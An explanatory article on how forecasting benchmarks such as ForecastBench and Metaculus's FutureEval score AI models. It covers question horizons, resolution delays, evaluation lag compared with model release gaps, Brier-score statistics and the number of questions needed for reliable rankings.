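# Resolution delay and question horizon in forecasting-based AI evaluation

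## What are question horizon and resolution delay?

Forecasting-based evaluation measures an AI system's abilities by asking it to estimate the probabilities of future events. An evaluator might ask a language model how likely it is that US unemployment will be higher in a year than it is today, then compare the answer with the official figure a year later. Researchers adopted the method from the study of human forecasters, where tournaments had identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) traces most current work on language models to Autocast, a 2022 benchmark on which the models of the day fell far short of human crowds. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by November 2026 the best AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on ordinary questions.

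Most AI tests can be scored the same day, but with a forecasting test the evaluator has to wait, and the length of the wait depends mostly on how far ahead the event is.

### How a question works

A forecasting question needs a date and a rule for settling it. The rule, called the resolution criteria, names a source and specifies what in that source counts as a yes. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* contrasts a bad question, "Will 2027 be especially hot?", with a better one, "Will NASA's GISTEMP data rank 2027 as the warmest year on record?" People could argue indefinitely about what counts as "especially hot", but they can settle the second question by checking NASA's temperature record in early 2028. Settling a question by its criteria is called resolution, and forecasts can't be scored against the real outcome until it happens.

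Experts do not have to grade forecasts, because a script can look up the outcomes in the source and score thousands of answers overnight. Essays and research tasks need competent readers, who are expensive and disagree with one another. People still have to use judgment when writing the resolution criteria for a forecasting question, and a loophole in the criteria can spoil the question however good the forecasts are.

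Questions about the future also prevent leakage, because nobody can train a model on an answer that does not exist yet. The questions and answers of ordinary benchmarks end up on the web and then in training data, so a model may score well from memory. Older forecasting benchmarks tried to avoid this by using events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing about the world. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark ForecastBench in a paper of the same name, list three weaknesses of that approach. Each new generation of models has a later cutoff, so the questions go stale. Stated cutoffs are estimates, and later stages of training can add newer facts to a model. Developers also have a financial motive to exaggerate their results. Questions about the future remove the first two problems and make such exaggeration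 much harder.

The protection lasts only until the question resolves, because a model trained later may have read the outcome. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs a constant supply of new questions. The protection also requires that the event has not yet happened, not just that the answer is unpublished. One question in *Futurex Online*, a set of prediction tasks for AI agents, concerns the number of diabetes-treatment items in England's prescribing statistics for 2025/26, due for publication around 20 August 2026. That financial year ended on 31 March, so pharmacies had dispensed all of the items more than four months before the answer was due.

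### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy takes its name from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For one yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over N questions the evaluator takes the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

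Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 on a single question score as follows.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.08 if the event happens and raises it by 0.32 if it doesn't. The higher forecast therefore improves the expected score only if the event is more than 80% likely. For example, if eight of ten events happen, a forecaster who gives every event 0.7 or 0.9 averages 0.17, while one who gives every event 0.8 averages 0.16.

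In general, if an event has probability p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when the forecaster reports p exactly, so statisticians call the score strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score. The second term is the same whatever the forecast and is largest for events near 50%, so a raw Brier score means little without some idea of how hard the questions were.

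Since March 2026 ForecastBench has led with a rescaled version, the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Higher is better, and always answering 0.5 earns 50%. The scores of 0.17 and 0.16 above become 58.8% and 60%. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of forecasters, but the index isn't strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first said it was, then withdrew the claim in a correction on 5 March 2026. On a single question, the index falls linearly with the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who wanted to maximize it would do best by answering 0 or 1.

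### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the most useful running example because it has operated since 2024 and covers a wide range of dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, releasing a new round of questions every two weeks, collecting probabilities from AI systems, and checking for outcomes every night. Each round now has 500 questions, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. The 2024 design had 1,000 questions, half of them "combination" questions about pairs of events, such as whether a stock index will reach a record and whether a recession will begin.

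Software generates dataset questions by filling in templates from regularly updated data series. The sources are ACLED (a database of armed conflict and protest), FRED and DBnomics (two collections of economic statistics), Yahoo! Finance, and tables in Wikipedia. In the notation of *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the forecaster sees data up to the forecast date f and estimates the probability that the series will be above a reference value v on a later date f + h. The reference value is usually the series' value on date f. The question horizon h is the time between making a forecast and the date in the question.

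ForecastBench requests eight forecasts for every dataset question, at horizons of 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days. The forecasts differ only in date, so researchers can compare one-week and one-year forecasts on the same subject. These horizons have stayed the same since the 2024 paper. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, from April 2026, lists the same horizons. Dominus (2026) checked the live benchmark in August for *The Copier Line* and still counted up to eight forecasts per dataset question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, announced updated dataset questions for the fall but no new horizons.

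Market questions come from Polymarket and Manifold, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, and from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench takes one forecast for each question, and the original question author's deadline sets the horizon. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from the round of 28 September 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* One was about casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan up to 30 September, two days away, another was about bird flu cases before 1 January 2026, about three months away, and a third was about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

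Market questions can also resolve before their deadline, which is called early resolution. If US health authorities had reported their ten-thousandth bird flu case in November, that question would have resolved yes immediately, but it could only resolve no at the deadline. Early resolution makes it hard to know in advance how long a market question will take to resolve.

The two types probably require different skills. Dataset questions depend more on looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which the Institute thinks language models do especially well, whereas market questions are often about a novel, one-off event. The leaderboard gives the two types equal weight. It also adjusts scores for difficulty, because models released a year apart rarely answer the same questions. The difference in type also makes results by horizon harder to interpret. A market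 question's deadline depends on its subject, so comparing short market questions with long ones partly means comparing different subjects, such as casualty counts and Mars landings.

### One question, date by date

One dataset question from the same September 2025 round asked whether the Philippines would see more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30-day period over roughly the previous year. Suppose a model released on 1 August 2025, with a knowledge cutoff of 31 March, answers this question, and ACLED takes ten days to publish the complete count. The model and the ten-day delay are invented, but the other dates follow ForecastBench's calendar, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

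| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Creation: ForecastBench draws the question for the round |
| 28 September 2025 | Forecast: the model gives its probability |
| 27 December 2025 | Event: the 30-day count ends |
| 6 January 2026 | Publication: ACLED's figures cover the whole period |
| 7 January 2026 | Scoring: the nightly update resolves the question |

The question horizon is 90 days, from 28 September to 27 December. The resolution delay, the time between making a forecast and its resolution, is 101 days because ACLED and the nightly update add 11 days. For many price series, the horizon and delay are nearly equal. For annual statistics like the English prescribing figures, most or all of the delay can be the wait for publication.

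Evaluation lag, by contrast, is the time between a model's release and the publication of a usable score for it. If this question were the whole test, the lag would be 159 days, from 1 August to 7 January, and the model would make its forecast 58 days in. In practice the lag may end before a given question resolves. ForecastBench lists a model 50 days after its first round, which here means 17 November, so riots in December don't affect the score it publishes that day.

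The knowledge cutoff creates another gap, because the model's training data stop 181 days before the forecast and cover only about the first half of the year that supplies the average. The benchmark makes up for some of this by putting a recent value of the series in the prompt, and teams can make up for more by letting their models search the web. But Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note that the supplied value is usually ten days old, because the Institute prepares the questions ten days early to leave time for surveys of human forecasters. At the 7-day horizon, a model that relies on the prompt alone is therefore predicting 17 days past its latest figure.

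A forecast's score can also change after it is first calculated. Statistical agencies and databases revise their numbers, and ForecastBench resolves dataset questions to the latest available data, so an outcome near the threshold can flip.

### Quick scores and distant events

An evaluator who wants a score soon has to ask about the near future, much of which is easy to predict from the present. One question in the September 2025 round was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400m individual medley a month later. Anyone who knows how rarely such records are broken can answer with high confidence and earn an excellent score. The round also included a FRED question on whether a measure of 30-year expected inflation would be higher in a year. Today's figure helps much less with that question, and a forecaster has to form a view on prices, policy and the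 economy. Questions with longer horizons may be harder because more can happen before they resolve. They may also require a different kind of judgment, which would matter more to someone who wants advice on a ten-year decision.

A 3,650-day forecast from that round will resolve in September 2035. Three of the eight horizons are three years or longer, so 750 of the 2,000 dataset forecasts in every round stay open for at least three years. Superforecasters answered ForecastBench's first questions in July 2024, and even the three-year forecasts from that summer will not resolve until July 2027.

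Resolved questions are scarce even at horizons well under ten years. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025. By 10 April 2026, about five months later, only some 100 of the 250 market questions in each round had resolved. The same month, Good Judgment complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions lean toward the shortest horizons and toward the dataset type. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters and has a commercial reason to find fault, but the questions' resolution dates are enough to explain the pattern it describes.

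Even short question horizons slow developers down. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects to live evaluation, in which researchers collect forecasts on open questions and wait for the questions to resolve, because each attempt to improve a system requires days or weeks of waiting. A team that wants to try twenty versions of a forecasting agent cannot wait a year for each, so it will tune on questions that resolve next week. Academic research also favors short horizons. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* attributes this to necessity, since scientists do not want to wait fifty years for their results. The one long-range exception it names, a study of twenty-five-year forecasts, covers only human forecasters.

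## How long after a model's release does its forecasting score arrive?

A new model's first forecasting score can take anything from a few weeks to most of a year to appear, and the question horizon often accounts for only a small part of that time. Evaluation lag is a sum of five waits:

evaluation lag = w + h + p + n + a

- w is the time from the model's release to the first round in which it makes forecasts.
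- h is the question horizon of the earliest questions to come due.
- p is the time the source needs to publish an outcome and the evaluator needs to check it.
- n is the further wait until enough questions have resolved to support a ranking.
- a is the time the evaluator spends on analysis and publication.

For the earliest questions, the resolution delay is h + p. Evaluators have some control over the rest. They can shorten w by holding rounds more often, and reduce a almost to zero by having software update a leaderboard every night.

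### ForecastBench's timetable

ForecastBench automates nearly everything after the forecasts come in. In the table below, D is the day on which forecasts are due.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| D − 10 | ForecastBench draws the questions and freezes the values that go with them |
| D, 00:00 UTC | ForecastBench publishes the 500 questions |
| D, 23:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
| D + 1 | ForecastBench publishes every team's forecasts |
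| About D + 10 | The model joins the preliminary leaderboard, once 225 dataset questions have resolved |
| D + 14 | Resolved forecasts become available for download |
| D + 50 | The model joins the main leaderboard |

Most of these dates come from Bastani and colleagues' autumn 2025 guide for outside teams, which says that resolution begins after 14 days. The preliminary leaderboard comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post. A ranking after ten days requires questions to resolve before day 14, so the process has probably become faster since the guide appeared.

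The threshold of 225 is 90% of the 250 dataset questions in a round. ForecastBench has no horizon between 7 and 30 days for dataset questions, so a ranking that appears on day 10 can only measure forecasts made one week ahead. That ranking also excludes market questions.

The main leaderboard has a longer wait because, according to the Institute's own analysis, a reliable estimate takes about 50 days of forecasts. By day 50, a model that joins every round will have forecast on days 0, 14, 28 and 42. Its 7-day forecasts from all four rounds will have come due, the last on day 49, and so will its 30-day forecasts from the first two rounds. That makes up to 1,500 dataset forecasts, two-thirds of them one week ahead. The first 90-day forecasts come due 40 days after the model first appears on the leaderboard.

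Rounds are held every two weeks, so a model released on a random day waits a week on average for the next one, if somebody has it ready to run. Developers can avoid this wait by submitting a model before its release. ForecastBench accepts any system built on a language model, does not require teams to share their code, and lets them appear anonymously on the leaderboard. A company could submit a model 50 days before launch and have a score on launch day. xAI and Google DeepMind already submit their own systems, although the Institute's post does not link them to unreleased models. Independent evaluators usually have to wait until a model is public.

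### GPT-5: 74 days

OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to the company's API (the interface through which other people's software calls its models), puts the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. ForecastBench's two-week cycle implies a round on 17 August, but the model first took part on 31 August. Bastani and colleagues gave 20 October as the date on which it would join the leaderboard, 74 days after release. Under the 2025 timetable the sum looks like this:

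24 (w) + 7 (h) + 7 (p) + 36 (n) + 0 (a) = 74 days

Waiting for more questions to resolve took up almost half of the lag between GPT-5's release and its score, and the 7-day horizon took up less than a tenth. If GPT-5 had joined the round on 17 August, the lag would have been 60 days. If the preliminary leaderboard had worked as it did in July 2026, a first ranking could have appeared around 10 September, 34 days after release.

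When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November, GPT-5 had been its newest flagship for 98 days, and GPT-5's main-leaderboard score had been due only 24 days earlier. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The 180-day forecasts from GPT-5's first round came due two weeks later, on 27 February. The 365-day forecasts came due on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI had released five newer flagships, and GPT-6 Astra followed three days later. The three-year forecasts will come due in August 2028.

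### GPT-4.5: first place after withdrawal

GPT-4.5 was the best language model in the updated ranking that Bastani and colleagues published in October 2025. Its difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). On market questions, it had got ahead largely by copying the market prices in its prompt. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring models, the company shut down API access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July 2025, about three months before the ranking came out.

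GPT-4.5 was available in OpenAI's API for 137 days. OpenAI released it as a research preview on 27 February 2025 and announced its withdrawal on 14 April, 46 days later. Even if ForecastBench had tested it on release day, a 50-day wait for its score would have ended after that announcement.

Once a model leaves the API, nobody can give it new questions or test better prompts there, so its score can change only as its old forecasts resolve. A company choosing a forecasting model in October 2025 could see that GPT-4.5 was the best model on the leaderboard, but could not build anything with it because it was no longer available through the API.

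GPT-4.5 was an extreme case because it was a preview. OpenAI can withdraw previews with as little as two weeks' notice. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown.

### The Metaculus tournament of spring 2026

The written analysis adds far more to the lag at Metaculus than at ForecastBench. In Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments, AI forecasting systems ("bots") compete with one another and with professional forecasters whom Metaculus chooses for their records. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, forecasting ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026 and the outcomes arrived between January and May. Each question stayed open to the bots for only 90 minutes, but its outcome could take much longer to arrive. One question asked for the average US gasoline price in April, which nobody could calculate until the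 month ended.

The analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), appeared on 2 September, 238 days after the first forecasts, 140 days after the last, and at least 94 days after the final outcomes.

Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same prompt but most with different models, and did not change them during the season. The most accurate of them used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released on 13 November 2025. The lag for GPT-5.1 in this analysis was therefore 293 days:

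- 55 days from its release to the start of the tournament
- 144 days from the start of the tournament to the end of May
- 94 days from the end of May to publication

The middle figure covers h, p and n together, because questions opened and resolved throughout the season. The last figure is a minimum, because the final outcome may have come earlier in May.

On 2 September, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6, released on 9 July. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had each been its newest model since GPT-5.1, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. The professionals' narrow and statistically insignificant win over the bots was therefore a result about models that were already several versions old.

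The outside developers had somewhat newer models, because Metaculus let them update their bots during the tournament. Of the ten highest-placed developers who answered Metaculus' survey, nine reported using GPT-5.4 for their final predictions. OpenAI released that model on 5 March, 57 days after the tournament began, so any of these bots that competed from the start must have used something else for their earlier forecasts. Allowing updates keeps the competition closer to the state of the art, but a bot's score for the season then reflects a changing system rather than a single model. Metaculus' own bots give a cleaner comparison between models, but those models are older.

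The time Metaculus spends on analysis has varied widely. Based on the publication dates Metaculus lists, the reports on its first four quarterly tournaments, which ran from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, appeared 9, 50, 82 and 118 days after the calendar quarter ended. Some results came out before the full reports. For example, Metaculus announced the winners for the second quarter of 2025 on 14 August, 73 days before it published its comparison with the professionals.

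The next season's report was no more up to date with the newest models. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) appeared on 1 December, after the release of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The blogger thezvi had already compared the two models' benchmark scores in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Metaculus also offers faster results. In February 2026 it introduced a leaderboard that tests major models with a fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) explains that the rankings update as those questions resolve. A score for GPT-5.1 could therefore have appeared there long before September. Another competition, MiniBench, restarts every two weeks with about 60 questions, which software writes and resolves from public data such as stock prices and economic statistics. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark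 is Starting* presents MiniBench as a way to give developers quick feedback and to identify good models faster than once a quarter, and expects the automation to make its results slightly noisier. Both options save time by reducing n and a. MiniBench also reduces h, so it has the limits of short questions.

### How long a model stays the newest

Whether a lag of 74 or 293 days matters depends on how soon the next model arrives. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives the dates needed to measure this for one developer. The table below counts only general-purpose flagships and leaves out smaller, cheaper and specialized versions. It also leaves out GPT-4.1, which came out two days before o3.

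| Model | API release | Days until the next flagship | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 48 | 14 July 2025 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 113 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 98 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 28 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 84 | None announced |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 50 | None announced |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 76 | None announced |
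| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 56 | None announced |

The median gap between flagship releases is 66 days, and the longest is 113. GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 on 3 September 2026 and had a successor in less than three months. A different definition of "flagship" would change individual figures, and counting every version would shorten the gaps.

When a model's score arrives, the remaining share of its time as the newest version is 1 − lag/gap, or zero if the lag is longer than the gap. The next table applies this formula to four horizons under favorable assumptions. The wait for a round is seven days, the average for a two-week cycle. Outcomes take three days to arrive, as ForecastBench's ten-day preliminary ranking implies for seven-day forecasts. The evaluator then publishes a score at once, so n and a are both zero.

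| Question horizon | Evaluation lag | Share left, median gap (66 days) | Share left, longest gap (113 days) | Models still the newest, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 17 days | 74% | 85% | 8 |
| 30 days | 40 days | 39% | 65% | 7 |
| 90 days | 100 days | 0% | 12% | 1 |
| 365 days | 375 days | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a horizon of 90 days, only o3 would still have been OpenAI's newest flagship when its score arrived. At 365 days, all eight models would have been replaced well before their scores arrived. To describe the current model, a benchmark therefore has to use questions that resolve within about a month.

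Waiting for a more reliable ranking uses up much of the time left before a model's successor is released. ForecastBench's 50-day rule and the same seven-day wait for a round add up to a lag of 57 days. That leaves 14% of the median gap between releases, and four of the eight models would already have had a successor, though GPT-5.6 would have had one for only a day. GPT-5 actually waited longer for its first round, and 24 of the 98 days before its successor remained, or 24%.

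These calculations cover only OpenAI's models, so "newest" means OpenAI's newest. Someone choosing among all developers must also count rival releases, which can only shorten the time a model is the newest available.

### What a late score is still good for

People keep using models after a successor appears, so a late score can still help them. Based on the shutdown dates in the table above, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 will each have spent between 491 and 604 days in the API. (The later dates come from the November 2026 version of OpenAI's list.) A score based on one-year forecasts would arrive while developers could still call these models. GPT-5, for instance, would have about 116 days left after a lag of 375 days. A score at ForecastBench's three-year horizon would arrive more than a year after each model's shutdown.

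A late score also adds to the record of progress, which shows roughly how much the best models improve during the delay. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' difficulty-adjusted Brier score was improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the best score improves by about 0.003 during a lag of 74 days, compared with a gap of 0.020 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters at the time. Over a lag of 375 days it improves by about 0.016, or four-fifths of that gap. Actual progress may be faster, since the same trend line reached parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error, and the Institute reported in July that several systems had probably reached it already.

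## How many resolved questions does a reliable ranking need?

GPT-5's first ForecastBench forecasts came due on 7 September 2025, about six weeks before the model received a score. It could have been ranked earlier, but the ranking would have depended heavily on luck. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will still score badly on about three in ten of them, and a handful of outcomes is too few for good and bad luck to even out.

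Brier scores also vary far more across questions than across models. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a study of how models revise their forecasts, found that the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores across its main panel of models, and the choice of model for 0.5%. With any one model left out, the share due to questions stayed between 83.1% and 90.2%. Two equally good models can therefore get very different scores if they answer different questions.

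Evaluators can remove most of this noise by giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question. If the remaining 14.3% of the variation on that panel is random, this pairing cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of about seven. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models, without web access, on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the squared errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.62, so the models tended to make large errors on the same events. At that correlation, pairing cuts the number needed by a smaller factor, about 2.6.

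When models have answered different questions, ForecastBench cannot compare them question by question, so it adjusts their scores for difficulty. It estimates difficulty from the market price's error on market questions and from all forecasters' results on dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this adjustment in simulations where it knew the forecasters' true order. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

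### The calculation for two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters answer the same n questions. On question i they give probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ, and the difference between their Brier scores is

dᵢ = (aᵢ − oᵢ)² − (bᵢ − oᵢ)²

The average of these differences estimates the true gap between the forecasters, δ. If the questions are independent and the differences have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√n. The usual test declares a winner when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the forecasters are equally good. For the test to detect a real gap 80% of the time (80% power), the gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

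δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n, so n = (2.8 × σ/δ)²

With an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 and a true gap of 0.02, n is 21², or about 440 questions.

The gap of 0.02 is the one between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption. For forecasts a and b, expanding the squares gives d = a² − b² − 2o(a − b), so once the forecasts are fixed, only the outcome o is random. If the event has probability p, the standard deviation of d is 2|a − b|√(p(1 − p)). For an event with a 50% chance this equals |a − b|, so 0.15 fits two forecasters who differ by about 15 percentage points on such questions.

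The data from Li and colleagues are consistent with this value. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1 on 1,501 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, which requires a standard deviation below about 0.19.

The number of questions grows with the square of the precision required, so halving the gap quadruples it. The table keeps σ at 0.15.

| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed | A gap of this size |
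|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 200 | GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, as measured by Bastani and colleagues |
| 0.020 | 440 | GPT-4.5 and superforecasters, October 2025 |
| 0.017 | 610 | Best models and superforecasters, March 2026, from Kučinskas and colleagues |
| 0.009 | 2,200 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, from Li and colleagues |
| 0.003 | 19,600 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, from Li and colleagues |

The gap in the last row is also roughly what to expect between successive flagship models. If the best models improve by 0.016 a year and a new flagship arrives every 66 days, each one should be about 0.003 better than its predecessor. ForecastBench releases about 13,000 questions a year, too few to detect that difference even if every question resolved at once. It can separate models that are a year apart, which takes about 690 questions by the same formula.

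Small live tests can reliably detect only large gaps. In August 2025 the developers of AIA Forecaster, an AI forecasting system, compared it with market prices on 64 open markets. Metaculus notes that the developers considered 64 too few to tell the two apart. Under the assumptions above, a test with 64 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.05 or more, over twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

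Ranking two forecasters takes fewer questions when they rarely disagree. Dominus compared the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts with the market price on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters were better by 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065 in the per-question score difference, probably because the superforecasters had seen a recent market price and often stayed close to it. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would still take about 110 questions, almost twice as many as had resolved.

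The shortage of market questions also makes the superforecasters' overall score less precise. ForecastBench gives the average on 57 market questions the same weight as the average on 521 dataset questions. If both types are equally noisy, the overall score from all 578 questions is only as precise as a simple average over about 205.

### Bots against professionals, spring 2026

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran a paired comparison of bots and ten professional forecasters on 99 of the questions the bots answered, combining each side's forecasts into a team forecast. It picked the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions. This is good practice, because picking bots by their scores on the same 99 questions would have included some that were just lucky.

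The bot team's average head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate. A one-sided test gave p = 0.247. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap is 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,650 shared questions, or about 17 tournaments of this size. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 on 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. By the same formula, about 35 questions would have been enough to detect a gap that large. As bots approach the best humans, evaluators need many more questions to tell which is ahead.

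As Metaculus points out, the data also don't establish a tie. The interval includes a professional lead of almost five points and a bot lead of more than two. Showing that two forecasters are about equal usually takes more data than finding a large difference. With a standard deviation of 0.15, showing that two equally good forecasters are within 0.01 Brier points of each other takes about 1,900 independent questions for 80% power.

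Small samples can also hide trends. Metaculus reported bot team scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03 in the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Bots appeared to be falling further behind while models were improving, but the intervals extended about ten points on each side, and a constant true score of −15 fits all four results.

The ranking of individual models is just as uncertain. After almost 300 questions each, Metaculus' bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 against its other bots, with an interval from 7.18 to 15.45, while its bot using the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62, with an interval from 5.12 to 12.11. The margin of about four points on either side equals more than four months of progress at the 0.9 points a month that Metaculus estimates for the best models.

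### Questions that share a cause

The calculations so far assume that questions are independent, but real questions often depend on the same events. A surprise interest-rate decision, for example, can move stock prices, bond yields and exchange rates at once. A forecaster who guessed the decision correctly by luck could score well on many questions from that one guess.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose the questions fall into groups of m, each group has one shared cause, and the Brier differences d of any two questions in a group have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent questions by a factor of

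design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 questions per cause and a correlation of 0.1 among them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which raises the required number of questions from 440 to about 1,280.

A correlation of 0.1 between outcomes can reflect a large shift in their probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip in the series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later flip has a one-third chance. Each later flip looks fair to someone who doesn't know the first result, and the correlation between any two of them is only 0.11. An election or a war can easily move probabilities from 50% to 67% or 33%.

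Adding more questions about the same cause soon stops making a ranking more reliable. The table shows what is needed to match the reliability of 441 independent questions when questions about the same cause have a correlation of 0.1.

| Questions per cause | Design effect | Questions needed | Separate causes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 441 | 441 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 617 | 124 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,279 | 64 |
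| 50 | 5.9 | 2,602 | 53 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 4,807 | 49 |

At this correlation, questions about one cause provide no more information than ten independent questions, however many an evaluator writes. A ranking therefore needs at least 45 separate causes. Software can write thousands of questions overnight, but this doesn't increase the number of separate causes in a given week.

The loss depends on how the forecasters disagree. If one is always more optimistic about stocks, a market crash moves all their Brier differences in the same direction. If the more optimistic forecaster varies by stock, the effects partly cancel. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the design effect from the questions alone, and the value of 0.1 used here is an illustration, not an estimate for any benchmark.

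FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that the Good Judgment Project, the best-known human forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years. That would be barely enough to detect a gap of 0.02 if all the questions were independent. Metaculus has scored about 12,000 questions in a decade. FutureSearch, which enters its own bot in Metaculus' tournaments, says that a live season has a few hundred questions and that scores move with sports upsets and news cycles.

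### One week, one series, many horizons

Automatically generated questions are especially likely to share causes. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count from ForecastBench's 2024 paper showing that 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from the conflict database ACLED and another 509 asked whether particular stocks would rise. In one round's seven-day forecasts, all the stock questions cover the same week of trading, so one bad day on the market can settle many of them together.

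Asking about one series at several horizons raises the count further. ForecastBench (2025), a conference presentation by the benchmark's team, gives about 11,250 forecasts per model for one round of the older, 1,000-question design. The total is 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32), where 8 is the number of horizons for an ordinary dataset question, and the 4 and 32 come from questions about pairs of events.

Forecasts made on the same day for one series overlap because the 180-day period includes the 90-day period. If a price moves as a random walk, with each day's change independent of the last, its changes over 90 and 180 days have a correlation of √(90/180) = 0.71. The answers to "Will it be higher than today?" at those two horizons then agree three times in four. Under the same assumption, if two forecasters disagree by the same amount and in the same direction at 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, their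 five results are about as informative as results on 2.3 independent questions.

Financial economists have the same problem when they test whether stock returns are predictable over several years. Monthly data give a new five-year return every month, but consecutive returns share 59 of their 60 months. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson warned in *Long-horizon predictability: a cautionary tale* (2019), which Paleka and colleagues cite, that such overlapping data add little to the few separate long periods. An evaluator with two years of one-year forecasts has about two separate years per series, even if the benchmark ran a round every two weeks.

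### ForecastBench's stability analysis

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 50-day wait after studying how quickly rankings settle. According to Dominus's summary, the stability of market-question rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. After 50 days, about 70% of the models in the top quarter keep their place there, compared with 25% if places were random. An early ranking can therefore identify a group of strong models fairly well, but about three in ten of the apparent leaders will drop out of that group. Waiting beyond 50 days helps little, and the order is still uncertain because stability levels off below 1.

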